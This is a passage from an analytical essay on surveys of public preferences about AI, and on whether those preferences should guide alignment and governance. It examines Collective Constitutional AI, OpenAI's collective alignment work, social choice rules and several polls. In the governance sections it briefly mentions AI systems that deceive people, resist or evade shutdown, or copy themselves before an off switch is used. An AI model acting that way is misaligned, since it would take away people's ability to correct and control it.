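The average of about 500 interviews per country is also misleading, because Claude's users aren't spread evenly around the world. In countries where few people use AI, those who do are likely to be richer, younger and better educated than their neighbours. Comparing Nigerian and American users may therefore mean comparing a small group of Nigerian professionals with a much broader group of Americans.

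The interviewer may also affect the answers. Someone talking to Claude about AI may feel awkward saying she wishes nobody had built it. She may also be careful because she knows Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, will read her answers. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning some users to a human interviewer or a plain questionnaire and comparing the answers.

The wording matters even more, because asking what people want *from* AI prompts them to name things it could do for them, such as helping at work or giving them more free time. Few people would think to answer that they want a treaty on superintelligence, or ten more years before it arrives. The students in Budapest had trouble picturing good futures beyond household convenience, and people who use AI mostly to draft text and fix code may likewise wish only for things close to what they already know.

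The interviews, like the workshops in Nigeria, Japan and Germany, are therefore more useful for finding scenarios to use in later surveys than for estimating how many people want each thing.

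## Whether public preferences should set the targets of AI alignment

Knowing what future people want does not settle how developers should train an AI to behave. If a good survey found that most people in most countries want people to keep meaningful work, an AI company that wanted to respect this wish would still have to decide what its chatbot should do when a manager asks for a plan to replace 40 call-centre workers with AI.

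To get from one to the other, someone has to make a judgement at every step:

| Step | In this example | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the wish | People want to keep work they find meaningful | Whether call-centre work counts |
| Find the threat | Employers replace staff with AI | Whether this will really cost people meaningful work |
| Find a behaviour that would help | The chatbot refuses, or helps but suggests retraining the staff | Whether either would save any jobs |
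| Write a principle | "Choose the response that best protects people's work" | How broad to make it |
| Settle conflicts | The manager wants useful help, and her firm may be close to bankruptcy | Which principle comes first |
| Train and check | The developers test the chatbot on similar requests | Whether it follows the principle, and whether that has the intended effect |

Many wishes fail at the third step because changing a model's behavior wouldn't fulfill them. If a chatbot refuses to help a manager plan redundancies, she can write the plan herself or use another company's chatbot, and the workers are no better off. A law on redundancies would probably do more for them. A model also can't slow down AI development or break up a monopoly by the way it answers users.

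Other wishes are easier to turn into alignment targets. If people want humans to approve important decisions, developers can train an AI agent to ask before it spends money or deletes files. The gap between what people want for society and how an AI system behaves also narrows as these systems are given more to do, because a system that runs a firm's hiring affects who has a job much more directly than a chatbot that drafts plans.

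### The case for asking the public

Developers have to choose an alignment target, whether or not they consult anyone else. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. In *Constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles and the model revises its answers to fit them. An AI system also replaces people in many of the comparisons, judging which of two answers fits the principles better. The values come from the people who compare answers in the first method and from the people who write the principles in the second.

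Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual judgements into decisions, to help them decide how to align AI when people's feedback differs. They expect that involving a broader range of people would make the system fairer and more widely accepted, give developers more accurate feedback about what is true, and make them less likely to miss something important.

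The argument from accuracy is strongest for questions of fact, where the errors in many independent opinions can cancel out. It is less clear that a large group is better than a small one at deciding whether a chatbot should write erotica. To test whether people are more accepting of a model shaped by the public, a company could tell a random half of its users where the model's rules came from.

Public input can also be a check on developers' values. People who design AI systems tend to be well educated and well paid, like the group whose preference for safety was weaker in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. A company with such staff could easily mistake their priorities for the public's.

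Conitzer and colleagues also point out that companies already combine people's preferences in ways that are hard to see. Some standard versions of training from human feedback implicitly use the Borda count, a voting rule that can pick a different winner when someone adds a near-copy of an option. Chatbots often produce several nearly identical answers, so this could happen often.

Taking an average has a different weakness, which is that it can reward exaggeration. Suppose three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and the first thinks it deserves a 3 but expects the other two to give it a 6. If she is honest, the average is 5. If she gives it a 0, the average drops to 4, which is closer to what she wanted. The median is 6 either way, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

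Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings avoids every problem, but developers can at least choose a rule openly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later research, treats alignment as a search for fair ways to include people's different values, rather than for a single set of human values.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to write a constitution with the public, asking people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened to the answers.

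The 1,002 participants were US adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot that included them had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.

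Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. One statement they removed expressed a wish that the AI report illegal activity. They reasoned that the model had no means of reporting anything and that a new principle wouldn't change that.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of group A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of group B:

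$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid A) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B)$$

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed the support of $\sqrt{0.723} \approx 85\%$ of each. A statement that 80% of each group agreed with would score 0.64 and be left out.

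*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the method as more democratic but warns that it involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The 85% threshold suggests the opposite problem, because a principle that a sizeable minority dislikes has almost no chance of being included. The public constitution therefore gives developers little guidance on the questions that divide people, which is where they most need it. The threshold was also partly arbitrary, since it depended on the length of Anthropic's own document. If the software had found three groups instead of two, the same score would have required about 90% support in each.

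The researchers then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several people merged the statements independently and settled their differences by discussion, but they still had to decide which statements meant the same thing.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

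Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and maths (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. On a standard test of social bias, the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, such as disability. It is unclear which model seemed less harmful, because the score is labelled "harmfulness" in the paper's table and "harmlessness" in its text.

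On a test that compares a model's answers with American public opinion, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles on impartiality that participants had asked for. A developer who tried to respect the public by training a model to give the most popular answer to every poll question would have gone against the participants' wishes.

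The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. The constitution also didn't specify what to do when two principles conflict, which left that decision to the model.

The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company used it to add a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It has since replaced that constitution with a new one, published in January 2026, which it expects to keep changing, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic treats the new document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and published it partly so that people can give feedback. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in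 fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped to write it. Experts may catch mistakes that the public would miss, but people have much less power when they comment on a published document than when they vote on what goes into it.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed some proposed rules and the behaviour of its models. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) presented results from about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

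Participants each saw between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

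The 80% agreement is weaker evidence for the Spec than it seems. If it counts pairs of responses, a model that ranked them at random would agree with people half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model read the Spec. The model might therefore have agreed with people almost as often without the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the responses again without it.

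OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read people's rankings and reasons and suggested new wording, while an AI model proposed changes and tested which ones brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the AI model missed. But a researcher couldn't read the answers of a million people. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

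OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected some because of its principles or because they weren't practical. It was cautious partly because participants had judged each response in isolation, without considering what would happen if a model gave such responses to everyone.

A company that followed everyone's choices about individual chatbot responses could still help create a world that few of them would choose. For example, someone may like a chatbot that writes a political message tailored to her cousin, but not want an election in which millions of voters receive such messages. To find out whether people's preferences conflict in this way, researchers would have to ask the same people about both individual responses and their combined effects on society.

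OpenAI's caution is reasonable, but it leaves the company to decide which preferences would have bad consequences, and the company could use the same argument to dismiss preferences that are merely inconvenient. OpenAI published the participants' answers, so outsiders can check what people said, but not how OpenAI weighed those answers in its review. OpenAI has also said it is investing in collective alignment and similar ways of collecting public feedback.

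In both projects, participants chose how a chatbot should behave. Neither company asked them which future they wanted or whether they wanted more powerful models.

### What people ask of AI systems

Even when people ask for the same behaviour, they may mean different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 49% of the 1,500 participants asked for truthfulness in their own words, and no other value reached 25%. The other 51% may also want it but not have mentioned it.

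Most people who wanted truthfulness wrote only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained what they meant had different ideas about where truth comes from. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on expert consensus and reputable sources, or on scientific processes such as peer review. A few wanted it to share knowledge even if it was unpopular, and to ignore political correctness.

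If someone asks whether a new diet is safe, an answer that reports only the medical consensus will please some people but may look like censorship to others. A developer who trains a single model to score highly on "truthfulness" has to favor one of these groups, perhaps without noticing.

On other matters, people disagreed openly. Of the 229 who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 131 wanted it to and 76 didn't. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say or do, 106 favoured them and 38 opposed them. These counts are approximate because the researchers had to interpret each answer. When two of them independently categorised the same sample, their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49).

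Many people attached conditions, such as wanting the AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked". These conditions make the disagreement easier to handle than the totals suggest, because a chatbot can be formal by default and chatty on request. They help less when one person's choice affects others, as when someone asks for help spreading a false story about a neighbour.

The researchers also suggest that chatbots' persistent false claims show that current training methods fail to identify what people want. But a company can know that its users want accuracy and not yet know how to provide it. The varied definitions of truth are much better evidence of a problem with how companies measure preferences.

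*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* compares how participants in Germany and the United States rated four reasons for adjusting an AI system's output: to make it accurate and reliable, to keep it safe, to reduce bias, and to show the world as it should be instead of as it is. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries. Reducing bias and depicting a better world had less, especially in Germany.

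Americans gave all four goals more support than Germans did. The researchers connect this with Americans' greater use of AI, but a stronger tendency to agree with survey questions could also raise their ratings, so the order of the four goals is more informative than the gap between the countries. The ratings also don't show which goal should take priority when two conflict, as when an accurate answer would explain how to engineer a virus.

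If Germans and Americans do want different things, companies could give them different models. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up. They also warn that separate models could divide people unnecessarily, and that AI systems with competing goals might come into conflict. Separate models make sense for tone or politeness, but they don't help with the largest questions about advanced AI, because people who want a world without superintelligence can't have that world if others build it.

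### Preferences as a guide to values

Some critics think aligning AI with people's preferences is a mistake, however well companies measure them. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that preferences are a poor substitute for the values and reasons behind them. A person may choose one answer over another because it is kinder, because it is shorter, or because she is tired, and a training method that records only her choice treats all three cases the same.

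The analysis of the 1,500 answers contains a similar criticism. A comparison between two answers doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one, or whether they chose it for themselves or for the good of society. It also gives a deep moral commitment no more weight than a preference about punctuation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected could agree on. We expect a good doctor to follow the standards of medicine, even when a patient would prefer antibiotics for a cold. An AI system that gives medical advice could have similar standards.

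This is a convincing criticism of training on quick choices, but not of asking the public. If the people affected have to agree on the standards, someone still has to find out what they think. Researchers can ask for principles, as in the Polis experiment, or for the reasons behind a choice, as OpenAI did. Answers about advanced AI can also change with the wording of the question or after a short conversation. That is another reason to ask people why they want something and whether they would still want it after hearing the other side.

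### Popular principles and right ones

A popular principle can be wrong. Large majorities have supported laws that most people now consider unjust, and a model trained on those majorities' preferences would have helped enforce those laws.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel discussed this problem in 2020. In Huang and colleagues' summary, he argues that the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He suggests looking for a fair procedure, one that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike the resulting principles might still accept them because they had an equal say. The reply to the objection is therefore that no one, including a developer, can be certain enough of what is right to impose it on everyone else.

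Huang and colleagues present their method as a possible example of a fair procedure, since every participant could propose statements and vote. But it was fair only among participants, who were all Americans familiar with generative AI, while people in more than 150 countries use Claude.

Some of those affected by AI can't vote. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children and animals, and suggest that others might have to represent them. People who aren't born yet are in the same position, and they have the most at stake in the long-term course of AI. A procedure can treat every participant equally and still ignore those who can't take part, so while fairness is a good reason to include more people, it doesn't guarantee a good result.

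### Cruel preferences

A more disturbing objection is that some people want others to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about extreme punishment, and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met its quality criteria.

One statement was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Two similar statements were about a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The researchers asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer such pain, and what share of the world's people deserve it forever. They counted as consistent only respondents who agreed with a statement, answered "forever" to the question about duration, and put the share at 1% or more.

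By this strict measure, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan wanted to create hell, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Percentages for the other two statements were mostly somewhat lower. Different versions of the measure gave about 16–19% for China and 10–14% for the United States.

Careless answers can't easily explain the results. Three of the seven points on the agreement scale counted as agreeing, and "forever" was one of 11 durations, so someone clicking at random would pass both tests with a probability of only

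$$\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{1}{11} \approx 4\%$$

But someone who always chose the most extreme answer would pass every time. The researchers warn that people answer such abstract questions unreliably, that translations may have changed the meaning, and that their online samples aren't representative. The difference between China and the United States is especially uncertain. If the 1,084 people were split equally among the countries, each country had only about 180, and the margin of error on the difference would be around 7 percentage points.

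Groups of this size would lose any majority vote, and the Polis experiment would have excluded their proposal by a wide margin. A more worrying result is that more than half of all respondents said at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. The median answer is therefore at least 1%, or more than 80 million people, so using the median to protect against exaggeration would not remove this view. Thinking that people deserve pain is different from wanting anyone to inflict it, but a developer who trained a system on judgements about what people deserve could easily miss the difference.

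The usual reply is to set limits that no vote can override. Many countries do this with constitutional rights, and a company could rule out torture before asking the public anything. This is surely right, but it means developers or governments have to make some moral decisions themselves, and the public can only choose within the limits they set.

The fact that some people have cruel preferences is also, in one respect, an argument for public input. The researchers' main fear is an AI system that faithfully obeys a fanatic. He would have little influence as one of a thousand people whose preferences guided the system, but total influence if he alone controlled it.

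### What people would want if they knew more

Another response to mistaken or cruel preferences is to follow the ones people would have under better conditions. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a version of this called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree.

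The woman who chooses a guaranteed job over a guaranteed income does so because she expects the government to stop the payments. If she is wrong, following her stated choice gives her something she wouldn't have wanted with better information. Her extrapolated preference would account for that mistake. Extrapolated preferences would also be less sensitive to question wording, and might exclude a wish for eternal punishment that came from a moment of anger.

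Nobody can observe what people would want under such conditions, so if a company claims that people would support its plans if they were wiser, nobody can prove it wrong. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's inconsistent answers correspond to anything real, and whether "correcting" answers could remove useful information or give someone an excuse to discard inconvenient feedback.

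What people would want if they were wiser may also depend on how they became wiser, since group deliberation and chatbot conversations had different effects in Hewitt and colleagues' comparison. If two reasonable ways of improving someone's thinking lead to different preferences, there may be no single answer for an AI system to find. Some cruel preferences might also survive, as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics may still endorse their values after such reflection.

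Researchers can test small steps in this direction, for example by telling a random half of respondents that the law guarantees the payments and seeing how many more of them choose the income. A developer who uses the corrected answer should be able to show what information changed people's minds, and that people made the change themselves after receiving it. Yudkowsky's proposal goes much further, because an AI system would predict the change without anyone having to agree to it.

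### Keeping the options open

The philosopher William MacAskill suggests aiming for what he calls *viatopia*, a state of society from which people have a good chance of reaching an excellent future, without deciding in advance what that future should be. Such a society would keep the risk of catastrophe low, allow different moral views to flourish, and avoid irreversible decisions until people have thought about them carefully. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes viatopia as a more refined version of the *long reflection*, the idea that humanity should think hard about its long-term goals before committing to any.

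Keeping different futures possible is an attractive target when people disagree or haven't made up their minds. Someone who wants superintelligence and someone who wants only limited tools might both prefer a world in which they can still argue about it. Researchers would also need to learn much less from surveys. They would only have to find out which futures people want to keep possible and which decisions people want to be able to reverse, rather than which of 12 futures they like best.

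Developers can also build some of this into AI systems' behaviour by training them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, to accept correction, and to point out when a decision would be hard to undo. As with meaningful work, though, most of the task falls to institutions, because training one model to behave well doesn't stop someone else from building one that behaves worse.

Keeping options open is itself a choice, which some people would reject. A person with an incurable disease may prefer a risky attempt at a cure to 40 years of careful thought. Someone certain that his religion or ideology is true has no reason to leave room for others. One option considered in research on fanaticism is to give all living people equal representation in such a process, but some of them would vote to end it. A society that wants to keep its options open therefore has to rule some out, including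 letting one group permanently decide for everyone.

Nobody seems to have asked the public directly whether its preferences should set the targets of AI alignment. A survey could ask people to choose between their favourite future, fixed permanently, and a world where that future is possible but later generations can choose differently. If many people chose the second, that would give developers a reason not to treat today's preferences as final.

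## Whether public preferences should guide AI governance

Many of the futures people want depend on laws and institutions rather than on how a chatbot answers. A government could use a survey of these preferences to set goals, choose policies, or show that the public would accept a policy the government already favours. Each use needs different survey questions. The public also has a stronger claim to decide the goals than to decide the technical means of reaching them.

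### Goals, policies and acceptance

Public opinion should count most when a government sets its goals. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 US adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to prioritise protecting workers. About half think it is that important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer to compete with China. People don't need to know how a language model works to hold such views. A truck driver, for example, knows how much his job is worth to him, even if an official knows more about how to protect it.

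Importance ratings don't require people to choose between goals, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026 did. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said the same of staying ahead of the rest of the world. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March which was the bigger risk, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead, and 23% weren't sure.

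Caution led by 50 points in one poll and 10 in the other. The different samples, dates and answer options may explain some of the gap, but it is also easier to choose safety over winning a race when the question doesn't mention that safety rules could help a rival win. A government that wants to know how highly people rank safety should use questions that mention that risk.

Policies depend more on technical facts than goals do. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters want a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. The goal, that humans should be able to stop AI, is clear and reasonable. But a law requiring a guaranteed switch would achieve little if nobody could build one, for example because a system might copy itself to other computers before it was switched off. Engineers have to judge whether a switch would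 work. If it wouldn't, the public can still say whether it would rather accept an imperfect switch or leave the systems unbuilt.

Goals and means can't always be separated this clearly, because people also care about the side effects of the means. For example, regulators might be able to enforce a pause either by inspecting a few large data centres or by monitoring what everyone runs on their own computers. Experts can estimate how well each method would work, but they have no special authority on how much privacy people should give up.

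*Acceptance* means whether people will tolerate a policy once they have to live with it. Someone may prefer an international regulator but put up with a national one. Someone else may support a pause in AI development when polled, then turn against it when it delays a treatment she needs. To measure acceptance, pollsters should describe the policy and its likely drawbacks, then ask whether people would tolerate it. High acceptance doesn't make a policy right, since people have put up with plenty of bad laws, but if acceptance is low, the government will have to persuade people or change the policy.

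### The case for giving the public a say

People should have some influence over decisions that affect them. The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who can picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night and worries about losing his job. He said he had no control over what happens.

Senator Bernie Sanders has said that the public has had "virtually no input into the AI revolution", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Americans do elect a Congress that could regulate AI, but they choose candidates for their views on taxes, abortion, immigration and much else, so an election reveals very little about what voters want from AI. Pollsters can ask about AI separately from those other issues.

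Companies and officials will make decisions about AI whether or not anyone measures what the public wants, and people with money will try to influence those decisions. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by technology executives and investors, ended the second quarter of 2026 with $31.5 million, after passing $20 million to affiliated groups. The group favours rapid development and lighter regulation. A survey gives wealthy respondents' answers no more weight than anyone else's.

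*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) argues that policies that ignore what people think risk losing both legitimacy and effectiveness. It cites 2023 surveys in which 82% of US voters agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate their own industry, and 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. Companies and officials that people don't trust can't plausibly claim to know what the public wants without asking.

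### The case for caution

Many people know very little about the decisions involved in governing AI. In a survey by Public First, 44% of Americans said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to create superintelligence. Only 23% thought trying was a good idea, but some of the others had presumably just learned of it from the survey.

Better-informed people are not necessarily keener on advanced AI. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette tested whether respondents knew which of 16 things AI could already do. Some 72% of high scorers, compared with 49% of low scorers, thought "superhuman AI" should never be developed, or should be developed only after developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

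The test may have contributed to this gap. It included questions about whether AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, which people who follow alarming news about AI are more likely to answer correctly. People who described their knowledge as advanced or expert were also unusually open to risk, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. The survey therefore doesn't show how education would affect public opinion, but it undermines the assumption that people are cautious only because they are ignorant.

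Public opinion also changes quickly. Dreksler and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes views becoming even more negative as more people used AI. Opinions about AI ought to change when AI does, so this is not necessarily a fault, but it is a good reason to repeat surveys and put review dates in laws instead of treating one month's poll as a permanent instruction.

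Elected representatives also have a duty to judge for themselves. Edmund Burke, the politician and philosopher, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. Members of parliament can question experts, hear secret evidence and spend weeks on a bill. They also have to choose between incompatible policies, while survey respondents can support both. Among people in the Future of Life Institute's sample who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, so at least 4% must have supported both.

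Burke's argument that representatives should use their own judgment is strongest when applied to policies. It gives them much less reason to replace people's goals with their own, and no reason to remain ignorant of what people want. Lundgren and Tallberg claim that policy departs from public preferences in several countries. A government may be right to do this, but it owes people an explanation.

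### People affected who have no vote

Only a few countries have companies that could build superintelligence soon, but everyone would have to live with the result. The Future of Life Institute's survey named four companies as working on expert-level AI (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta). All four are American, so a Kenyan, for example, has no vote on the laws that govern them.

One option is to count each country's preferences only at home. This works well for decisions whose effects mostly stay there, such as whether schools use AI tutors. It works badly for superintelligence, because a country that wants it can build it alone, while a country that wants a world without it can't bring that about alone. Suppose five countries are able to build it, and each has an 80% chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them builds it is only

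$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

Superintelligence would then probably arrive even though each country would probably have rejected it.

The other option is to count everyone's preferences together. Countries that build AI could then no longer impose its risks on others without their agreement. But the most populous countries would dominate the result, and no world government exists to carry it out. Surveys have found more positive attitudes to AI in India, Nigeria and China than in the United States, so a world vote could favour faster development than Americans want. The six-country poll on a pause can't show whether it would, because all six countries are rich and Western.

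A sensible compromise would be to decide local matters locally and require wider agreement on risks that cross borders and could cause irreversible harm. Governments could negotiate such agreements by treaty, and surveys in countries that don't build advanced AI could help their governments decide what to ask for. But requiring wider agreement would cause delays. If advanced AI could cure a disease, some patients, including those in countries with no say, would die while waiting for a hundred governments to agree.

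Future people can't answer surveys. Pollsters could ask today's respondents to choose on behalf of someone born in 2100, but they would learn only what people now imagine that person will want. The interests of future people are another reason to keep decisions about AI reversible.

### National leadership and shared control

Americans seem to want both to lead the world in AI and to share control of it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research organisation, and weighted to match the national population. On a scale up to 10, 72% of respondents gave a rating of 6 or higher to the importance of US leadership in AI, 72% to how concerned they would be if China led, and 78% to monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems.

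The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose another option, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership, ahead of the US government, private firms, a foreign government or no oversight.

Wanting US leadership didn't turn people against multinational control. Sargent and colleagues found that each extra point of importance people gave to US leadership was associated with about 18% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" ($e^{0.162} \approx 1.18$), and about 26% higher odds of choosing the US government. Concern about China was associated with choosing the US government or private firms, but not significantly with choosing a multinational partnership. These estimates hold age, sex, income and the other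 attitudes constant.

Someone can want American companies to have the best technology and also want an international body to run the most dangerous systems, as long as the two goals don't conflict. Respondents never had to choose between them, so the survey can't show what they would give up to keep American companies ahead.

Support for cooperation is also weaker than it first appears. A public-private partnership might involve only the US government and one American company, with no international cooperation. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people who trust none of these institutions, or who don't want anyone to operate such systems, would naturally choose it too. Future surveys should offer "nobody should build them" as a separate answer.

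Other American evidence supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. Dreksler and colleagues cite a July 2023 survey in which US voters heard arguments for international and national regulation of AI, and 41% then preferred international regulation while 24% preferred national. They also cite a survey in which 58% of British adults doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety.

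### The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey

Campaigners have used polls to argue that the public is on their side. A prominent example is the Future of Life Institute's survey, for which Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults through text messages and an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm says it selected all respondents randomly and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which would be misleading if the panel consisted of volunteers.

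The questionnaire was more balanced than one might expect from a campaigning group. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They read arguments on both sides and rated 13 possible benefits and 12 possible risks. But they read that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks, with no mention of researchers who disagree.

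The headline result was that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. This group combines two very different views, since about 30% of all respondents wanted no superhuman AI ever, while 34% would allow it once it was safe. A further 16% favoured developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. A newspaper could therefore use the same data to report that 64% oppose building superhuman AI now, or that half would accept it under some conditions.

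The Future of Life Institute also stated that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but that was the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Development through normal business processes is arguably closer to the status quo, so 16% would have been a fairer figure. That is still a small minority, and the institute's broader conclusion that most Americans want more caution still holds.

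The institute has its own position, having put forward the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* reports that the letter cites the 5% figure. Hardin (2026) wrote in a later press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in, again citing a poll.

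Publishing a poll that supports one's case is not dishonest. But if public approval became a legal condition for building superintelligence, an independent body would have to measure it, using a question and a threshold that supporters and opponents had agreed on in advance. Otherwise, each side could commission its own poll and claim that the public agreed with it.

### The October 2026 voter poll

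Days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on another Bryson Gillette survey, of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of the voters surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

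The first answer is about policy and the second is a forecast. At least 19% of voters must have given both, and the true share is probably much higher. Some of these people may oppose superintelligence only because they expect humans to lose control of it, and might welcome a version that humans could control. Others may want a public body, rather than companies, to build it.

The poll also doesn't show that opinions about superintelligence would change anyone's vote. A voter can strongly oppose it and still choose a candidate because of rent or petrol prices. In July, Axios wrote that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

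Other American polls give different levels of opposition, largely because they ask about different things:

| Poll | Position | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2026 | Companies shouldn't build superintelligent AI | 58% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable | 64% |
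| Data for Progress, 2026 | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% |

The last result, from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, concerns a bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a week earlier. The bill combines a pause with a ban on systems that, as the article describes it, can resist human attempts to shut them down. Few people would defend such systems, but a voter who wanted only the pause still had to decide whether to accept the ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) says in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician who cited only one of these polls could make voters seem much more certain than they are.

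### How to test a sponsored poll

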